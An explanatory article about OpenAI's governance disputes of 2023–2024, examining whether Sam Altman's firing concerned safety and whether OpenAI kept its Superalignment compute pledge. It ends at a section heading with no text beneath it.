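# How the OpenAI controversies of 2024 became a case against voluntary AI safety governance

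## What is voluntary AI safety governance, and what had OpenAI promised?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Between November 2023 and October 2024, it had several public disputes involving safety. Its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Press reports said that OpenAI had not met a pledge of computing power for safety research, and that its exit contracts threatened former staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. Senior safety researchers resigned, and OpenAI closed their teams. During 2024, several critics, including two of the directors who had voted Altman out, concluded from these events that governments cannot leave AI companies to govern their own safety. The strength of their case depends partly on what OpenAI had promised before the disputes began and on who could have held it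 to those promises.

### Voluntary governance and its forms

Voluntary governance means safety rules, structures and promises that a company adopts by choice and that no outside authority can enforce. Many writers call it self-regulation or self-governance. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) defines it by the absence of a direct legal mandate. *Beyond Training* (2026) emphasizes that companies set the standards themselves, and that reputation, contracts and pressure between firms take the place of legal enforcement. A company that breaks a voluntary promise can therefore still lose customers, staff or goodwill. But according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the leading AI developers write their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them alone, and no institution can compel a developer to delay or withdraw a product.

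Voluntary governance has advantages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal exposure, and use the same practices across many countries. The drawback is that nothing happens to a company that signs up and then does little. It may keep only part of its promise, or carry it out in a way outsiders can't check, and still get credit for having promised.

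Voluntary governance of AI safety comes in four forms:

- company structure, meaning who owns the company, who sits on its board and whose interests the directors must serve;
- public pledges, which a company makes to the world at large;
- internal safety teams, whose staff study or test for the dangers of the company's own systems;
- commitments made jointly with governments, which officials negotiate and announce but do not enforce.

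These four forms of voluntary governance vary widely in how hard they are to undo. A company can rewrite a web page in an afternoon and reassign a team in a week, but changing who controls the company takes contracts, lawyers and sometimes the consent of the state. OpenAI had adopted all four by the autumn of 2023.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. Altman said that year that the advantage of this form was that the founders had no duty to shareholders and could do whatever they thought best (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). In an early email to Musk, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that a group of five decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious.

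Research on large AI models turned out to need far more money than donors were likely to give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, that could take investment while remaining under the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its founding principles came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

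Altman described much the same arrangement in May 2023. *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* stressed that every director owed a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) to the nonprofit's mission, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not the investors. The board also had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. From then on, Fan and Nguyen explain, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology would not apply to the new systems. OpenAI's early 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the nonprofit could cancel the company's equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

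The board's most direct power was over the chief executive. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, explained during the crisis that the directors could remove Altman without consulting any investor. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no board seat. Unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked.

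Altman had told the Senate that most of OpenAI's directors were independent. By November 2023 the board had six members, and half of them worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

This structure only partly fits the definition of voluntary governance. OpenAI chose it freely, but a charity cannot freely abandon its purpose. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain later argued in *An Open Letter* to state attorneys general that the founders had given the nonprofit a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. They also quote the company's operating agreement, which placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit. So there was an outside authority of a kind, but it oversaw the charitable purpose, not whether a particular model was safe to release.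 The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit side into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside profit.

The board's control was also limited in practice because it did not extend to OpenAI's funding or computing power. Much of Microsoft's investment took the form of cloud computing, and Confino noted at the time that Microsoft could withhold it. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him that the investors had little formal say but "a lot to say because they provide the capital."

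### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. The company accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. The 2019 contracts gave the Charter unusual weight by placing it above investors' claims.

OpenAI's most striking promise was to stop competing with and start helping another project if it shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The details were left to "case-by-case agreements." OpenAI would judge nearly everything in the clause, including which rivals qualified and how likely they were to succeed, so an outsider would have found it hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

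OpenAI also kept the power to change its principles. It issued a new set in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) found that it put much less emphasis on AGI than the earlier set. Both state the aim of benefiting all of humanity, but the earlier set referred explicitly to building the technology safely.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* contained similar pledges. OpenAI supported independent audits before new systems were released, and public standards for when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw one from use. It called these measures important but set no dates and named no auditors.

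### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, a new research group led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Current methods depend on people judging whether a system has behaved well, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that these methods would fail once systems became much smarter than the people judging them. The team had four years to find a better method.

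The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do alignment work at great scale. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people assess answers too difficult for them to assess alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models. As a final check, it would deliberately train misaligned models to find out whether its methods caught them.

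The plan needed a lot of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. This covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge did not grow as the company bought more chips. The compute was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute," and was not promised to the team alone. OpenAI set no timetable within the four years and published no total, so outsiders could not work out what 20% came to. People later remembered the pledge more loosely. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), for example, described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources for the team, which is a larger and simpler promise than the one OpenAI made.

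The team's job was research, and the announcement gave it no say over which products OpenAI released. Its resources depended on the same management that ran the rest of the company. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that safety teams inside AI companies generally have this weakness, and that they cannot stand up to a chief executive unless something protects their members from dismissal and their budgets from cuts.

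### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, that is, by having people try to make them do harm, with testers from inside and outside the company;
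2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and how it fared in safety tests;
7. support research on risks to society, and "empower" their trust and safety teams;
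8. build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments that referred to particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released. The text listed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as part of the existing frontier, so these commitments began with its successor. Wang and colleagues record that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best.

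The commitments had clear gaps from the start. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had agreed to test their models but not on what to do about a bad result. They did not have to brief senior managers before a release, let alone postpone it. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The government did not set up any way to monitor them either. The commitments also did not cover how a company should be owned, how much computing power it should spend on safety, or whether its employees may criticise it in public, all of which were at issue at OpenAI over the following year.

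The White House openly presented the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, offered them in *Moving AI governance forward* as a contribution to the debate over new laws. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Wang and colleagues later scored 16 signatories on how well they had kept the commitments, counting only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% against an average of 53%.

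### The law at the time

In the summer of 2023, AI developers in the United States were subject to the same contract, employment, securities and consumer law as any other business, but no federal statute required them to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Michael Depp, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), described the administration's work on AI risk up to that July as mostly nonbinding, and thought going further would take an act of Congress. Congress was not close to passing one. Two groups of senators had proposed frameworks for a comprehensive law, but Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), the law firm's October survey, found no consensus behind any approach.

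On 30 October 2023, eighteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman, President Biden signed an executive order containing the first binding federal rules aimed at advanced models. The Mercatus Center noted that the order imposed testing and reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national defence. The order gave the government information about new models but no power to license them. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

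### Why OpenAI looked like the best test

With so little law in place, AI safety depended largely on the companies, and OpenAI had gone further than most in limiting its own freedom to act. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that "if any company could have successfully governed itself," it would have been OpenAI. They pointed to its nonprofit origin and to a board charged with upholding the mission after investors arrived. They wrote this after losing their board seats, and the claim helps their argument, since a failure at the most promising company is stronger evidence against self-governance than a failure at an ordinary one.

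Others gave similar reasons. Salib was struck by how openly OpenAI spoke about the danger of its own product, which companies normally don't do. In 2023, Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Caputo credited AI companies with building safeguards into their structure before they had anything to sell.

Fan and Nguyen are less impressed, and think that concentrating such decisions in a few busy people should have caused concern from the beginning. Altman admitted in 2015 that he had "very little" experience with nonprofits. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had also designed a governance structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company and gain power over it in stages. But it was OpenAI's board that used its powers in November 2023.

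### Chronology, November 2023 to October 2024

The dates for the board crisis follow Fan and Nguyen.

- 17 November 2023: The board fires Altman, stating that he was "not consistently candid" with it; Brockman loses the chair and resigns.
- 19 November 2023: Emmett Shear becomes interim chief executive in place of Mira Murati, who had held the post for two days.
- 20 November 2023: Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returns and the board resigns.
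- 21 November 2023: OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing catastrophic risks; the board keeps the final say, Gizmodo reports.
- 8 March 2024: Three new directors join the board, and Altman regains his seat.
- 14–17 May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign, and OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
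- 17 May 2024: The news site Vox reports on the exit agreements and their threat to vested equity, the shares that staff had already earned.
- 21 May 2024: Fortune (2024) reports, from half a dozen sources, that the Superalignment team never received the promised compute.
- 26 May 2024: Toner and McCauley call for government regulation in *The Economist*.
- 4 June 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
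- July 2024: Microsoft gives up the observer seat on OpenAI's board that it had gained after the crisis.
- September 2024: OpenAI establishes an independent board committee to oversee safety and security.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models.
- 2 October 2024: OpenAI announces $6.6 billion in new funding, which depends on a change to its corporate structure.
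- 23 October 2024: Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announces his departure, and the company disbands the team.

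## Was the 2023 firing of Sam Altman about safety?

Critics of voluntary governance build their argument from several events at OpenAI, starting with the board crisis of November 2023. The crisis supports their argument only if it had something to do with safety. If the board removed Altman because he set colleagues against each other, it was dealing with a personnel problem.

The directors explained very little at the time. Much of the detail came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, and several of the people involved testified.

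### Five days in November

The only reason the board's statement gave for removing Altman was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered them in exercising their responsibilities, according to the text in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The board gave no examples and cited no safety problem. The four directors who voted for the removal were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo.

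The directors quickly lost control of events. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup". Fortune (2023) reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and first interim chief executive, moved to rehire Altman. Microsoft offered to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff. Over the weekend the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival, would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended.

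The two sides understood the board's job differently. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner's reply in his sworn deposition of October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. She said that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer made sense for a board whose duty was to humanity and not to investors. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was definitely wrong at that point.

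Nearly all staff threatened to leave. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part and voted to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

### OpenAI's own review

The new board appointed a committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to oversee a review of what had happened. In December 2023 they chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents.

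The strongest evidence that the firing was not about safety is the summary of WilmerHale's review that OpenAI published in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out the pace of development, the company's finances, and its statements to investors, customers and business partners, which left a loss of trust between the directors and Altman as the explanation. The firm found that the board had acted within its powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024).

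Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Emmett Shear, Murati's successor, wrote on X on 20 November 2023 that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors who fired Altman had picked Shear, so he had no obvious reason to play down their motives.

Toner and McCauley called for government regulation in *The Economist* in May 2024, and Taylor and Summers replied there four days later. They rejected the former directors' account and cited the WilmerHale finding as proof that no AI safety concern had required replacing Altman. They also said they had found him forthcoming and collegial in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience with him is little evidence about the period in dispute, because both men joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

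Sutskever's deposition supports some of WilmerHale's criticism. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and waited until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever also described friction that had no clear connection with safety. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her. Within weeks he was working with Toner to remove Altman. These facts alone could reasonably suggest that the whole affair was a power struggle.

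### Why the directors thought candour mattered

Toner gave her fullest early account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* at the end of May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked. After her article appeared, she said, he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

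Only the complaint about safety processes is directly about safety. The ChatGPT complaint is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Taylor and Summers pointed out in their reply that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is relevant to how risky the launch was, but not to whether the directors should have been told beforehand. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified in 2026 that it had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness. But her testimony on this point matches what Toner had said two years earlier.

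McCauley explained at the trial why the directors cared so much about candour. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board in 2018, because its designers meant it to resist investor pressure. But the structure worked only if management kept the board informed, and by 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Her testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), also covered Altman's resistance to oversight, complaints from senior leaders and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on his behaviour.

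She argues that to hold OpenAI to its mission, the directors had to know which systems the company was releasing and whether anyone had checked them. They got most of that information from the chief executive. If he misreported it, they could not tell a careful release from a careless one and would not know when to use their power to dismiss him. In her view, they did not need to have found a dangerous product to conclude that they could no longer oversee safety.

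The reasoning is sound, but without some limit, almost any dishonesty by the head of an AI company could count as a safety failure. The argument needs evidence that Altman misinformed people about safety in particular, and that evidence consists mainly of two incidents.

### The India test

OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review new models before release. Microsoft nevertheless ran an early version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, described the episode at the trial, according to AIChief.

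According to an April 2026 article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*, McCauley learned about it by chance, when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Zvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, an instalment of his AI newsletter. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that the incident "was kind of completely ignored".

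Nobody seems to have come to harm. Campbell said that the model posed no significant risk but that the precedent worried her, because OpenAI needed to be following its safety procedures reliably before its models became more powerful. Microsoft, not OpenAI, gave users access to the model. The former directors could fault Altman for his silence, which closely fits their complaint about him. A required safety review had not taken place, Altman did not tell the board, and a director found out in a corridor.

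### The Sutskever memos and GPT-4 Turbo

The other incident comes from documents that Sutskever compiled in the autumn of 2023. He had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo on Altman and a separate one on Brockman, and sent them by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid they would leak. He did not send the memo to Altman, who he said would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

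The memo on Altman opens with an accusation that he "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and pits them against one another. This is mostly a complaint about management. The examples that Farrow and Marantz drew from the memos and from notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, concern both management and safety. Altman supposedly offered the same job to two people, told conflicting stories about who should appear on a live stream, and was deceptive about safety requirements. The reporters found no "smoking gun" in either collection, but described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase also quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The cumulative case repeatedly relies on this idea that a pattern can matter more than the individual incidents.

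Sutskever did connect Altman's conduct with safety, but indirectly, because he thought a company run this way would do any difficult thing badly. He wrote that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". At the trial, he said more broadly that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported.

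One section of the memo concerns safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. It alleges that Altman misled Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought the model had to go before the DSB. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever conceded that he had relied on Murati and had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

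Murati was in a much better position to know. In a video deposition played at the trial, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Her testimony is the best single piece of evidence for a link between Altman's candour and safety, because she was under oath and describing a conversation she had taken part in. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, even though he had created "chaos" and sometimes deceived her.

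It remains unclear whether anyone skipped the review. AI Directory reports that Murati had the model go through the DSB anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo put this version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired at $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true.

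Murati's testimony does not independently confirm the memo, because Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from her. He did not check her accounts with the other people involved because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." In its favor, his own testimony runs against his financial interest. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he now runs a competing AI company.

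### How far did the WilmerHale review go?

Farrow and Marantz also questioned the review that had cleared Altman. According to Zvi's summary of their article, Summers and Taylor had promised to investigate Altman's earlier conduct but ended up investigating a few specific claims of possible criminality. Zvi calls the investigation "mostly fake", which goes further than the reporters' quoted findings. He thinks their article is broadly fair, though its writing tends to make things look suspicious.

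OpenAI never published a full report, only the summary. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had "submitted their report", but the *New Yorker* describes oral briefings, and OpenAI's summary also refers to WilmerHale briefing the committee. Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz they were shocked at how little the company had disclosed. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some board members thought doubts about the review might require another investigation.

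Sutskever confirmed that the lawyers had interviewed him and said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been too removed from it to judge.

If the reporters are right, the review deserves little weight as a judgment of Altman's honesty. Its finding about product safety is better supported, because the directors who fired him have said much the same. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified in 2026 that the firing had no single cause, and that she cited Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. She did not claim that the board had discovered a dangerous model.

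The review also contradicts the former directors less than Taylor and Summers suggested. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which were that Altman had not been candid and that this had hindered the board's work. WilmerHale therefore accepted that the directors had acted for the reason they gave, though the published summary leaves open whether they were right about Altman.

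### The outcome of Musk v. OpenAI

The trial did not settle whether the firing was about safety either. Musk had sued over a different issue. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves, and wanted $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit. The firing came up as evidence of how Altman had treated the nonprofit's board.

Altman denied the central accusation, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He blamed "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he described himself as honest and trustworthy, and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

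On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that they did not rule on the merits. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI therefore won without the court deciding whether Altman had misled anyone. Before the trial, the public had mostly had a brief statement, the company's summary of its own review, and the recollections of two directors who had lost their seats. The trial added sworn evidence from Murati and Sutskever, who had both helped to bring Altman back.

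### Which link to safety holds up

The evidence does not support the claim that the board fired Altman because it thought a product was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. WilmerHale rejected the claim, Shear denied it at the time, and neither Toner nor McCauley gave it as the reason under oath.

There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them. They believed he had not been fully honest about several things, including safety reviews. The India test and Murati's testimony both support this, although neither incident is known to have caused harm and Altman denies any intent to deceive. The crisis therefore adds evidence about oversight to the case against voluntary safety governance.

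Whatever the directors' motives were, they could not keep Altman out for a week against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, even though nobody disputed their legal power to dismiss him. A future board that found a model dangerous would have the same formal power over the chief executive, but would depend on the same employees and investor to carry out its decision. Campbell testified that the replacement directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors.

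## Did OpenAI break its promises on computing power and safety testing?

Sutskever, who had compiled the memos against Altman, also co-led the Superalignment team. OpenAI made its most specific safety promise, the compute pledge of July 2023, to support that team's work. Critics say OpenAI broke that pledge, and they make a similar charge about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 after what some staff described as a rushed week of safety tests. There is good evidence that the team got far less compute than it expected, but OpenAI worded the pledge so loosely that a breach is hard to prove. The evidence on GPT-4o shows that OpenAI rushed the tests, but it is doubtful that any public promise ruled that out.

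### The wording of the compute pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement of 5 July 2023. The opening lines introduced the new team and said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI assigned the compute, over four years, to the wider problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on. Anyone who read only the opening lines would have thought the compute was for the new team.

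In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview published three weeks later, Filan (2023) got a little more detail. Leike told him that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had or had on order at the time, but didn't give a total. He said OpenAI picked 20% because the number had to be large enough to prove it was serious, while a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether it could still train frontier models. He thought the pledge might plausibly exceed all other investments in alignment combined. He was as unclear as the announcement about who would receive the compute, saying it was going "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

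Leike also explained that the compute was for running copies of the team's automated researcher once it was built, since more copies could do more alignment research. The pledge was an assurance that the chips would be available when the team needed them. On his schedule, the automated researcher would be mostly finished after three years, in mid-2026, so the team would need the most compute late in the project. He acknowledged that the team might use much less than 20%, or might have to ask for more.

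### Three ways to read 20%

The team itself never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the figure. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported this from a source familiar with the team's work, who said there were no clear metrics and gave three possible readings:

- 20% each year for four years;
- 5% a year for four years, which adds up to 20%;
- 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

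The public was no better informed. In July 2023 the South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had not yet bought.

The readings differ so much partly because "compute" can mean two things. It can mean the chips themselves, in which case the researchers would have a fifth of them for the whole four years. It can also mean a fixed stock of computing time that a company uses up, like credit with a cloud provider. A fifth of that stock, spread over four years, is 5% of it a year. The stock reading is plausible because OpenAI got much of its compute from Microsoft's cloud, but it makes the pledge much smaller than it sounded.

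### What the team received

Kahn is Fortune's AI editor, and his article of 21 May 2024 was the first detailed report of a shortfall. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told him that it had never received the promised compute. It had only an ordinary allocation, which was far smaller and which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for projects that came up between reassessments, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

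In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike made the same complaint publicly when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". William Saunders, a former member, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". His written testimony, Saunders (2024), gives no figures.

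Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. That would make the shortage partly a result of the crisis. A sixth said the problems had been there from the start, which would mean OpenAI was falling short of its promise even while Sutskever, the team's co-leader, sat on its board.

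In an April 2026 *New Yorker* passage that Zvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz report that the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, because the commitment had never been realistic.

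These accounts agree, but they do not amount to ten or twelve independent witnesses. The team had only about 25 members when it closed, so some of the people who spoke to *The New Yorker* in 2026 may well have spoken to Kahn in 2024. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. Leike now works for Anthropic, a competitor. But team members were well placed to know whether their requests had been granted, and OpenAI has never published figures that contradict them.

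Murati's reported remark is the most damaging part. It implies that OpenAI had no plan to deliver most of the compute later, which could otherwise have explained a small allocation in the first year. It also conflicts with what Leike said in July 2023, when he defended 20% as a share the company could spare. But Murati's side of the conversation is missing, and she may have meant only that the team could not have a fifth of the chips at once.

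OpenAI had already benefited from the pledge by then. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and they estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Zvi's main objection is that people made decisions because of the promise and then heard that it had never been realistic. The objection is fair even if OpenAI could argue that it kept to the letter of the pledge.

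### What does 1% to 2% mean?

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, where one unit is enough chips to do a certain amount of work in a year. The table shows what each reading would require, first as a share of those 100 units and then as a share of a fleet that has grown to 300 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed per year | Share of a fleet of 100 | Share of a fleet of 300 |
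|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Even spread over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 to 2, then 14 to 17 | 1% to 2%, then 14% to 17% | 0.3% to 0.7%, then 4.7% to 5.7% |

If the four people measured the team's share against the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team got 1 or 2 units a year. That is well short of an even spread, though it would fit a plan to deliver most of the compute in the last year. If they measured it against OpenAI's later compute, and that had tripled, the team got 3 to 6 units a year, roughly what an even spread requires. So the 1% to 2% figure is little evidence either way unless we know what it is a percentage of.

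Some of Kahn's evidence has the same weakness. All his sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But the team lasted only about ten months. If OpenAI had spread the promised compute exactly evenly, the team would have used about 4 of its 20 units by the time it closed, and what the sources said would still have been true.

Still, the arithmetic helps OpenAI less than it first appears to. For 5 units to be 1% to 2% of the fleet, the fleet has to be between 250 and 500 units. Leike's definition of "secured" already included chips on order, so OpenAI would have needed at least two and a half times everything it had owned, rented or ordered in July 2023, and needed it while the team still existed. That is possible for a company growing as fast as OpenAI was, but it is a lot to assume. If the four people were counting chips, the old chips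 weaken OpenAI's case further, since an old chip does less work than a new one.

If the promise meant 20% every year, the reading most generous to the team, OpenAI clearly fell short, because the fleet would have had to grow to at least 1,000 units for the figures to match. If it meant an even spread over the four years, OpenAI probably fell short. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the last year, nobody can say yet whether it kept the promise, because the four years end in July 2027. But that would be an odd way to keep it after closing the team that was supposed to be the main user.

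### OpenAI's answer to the senators

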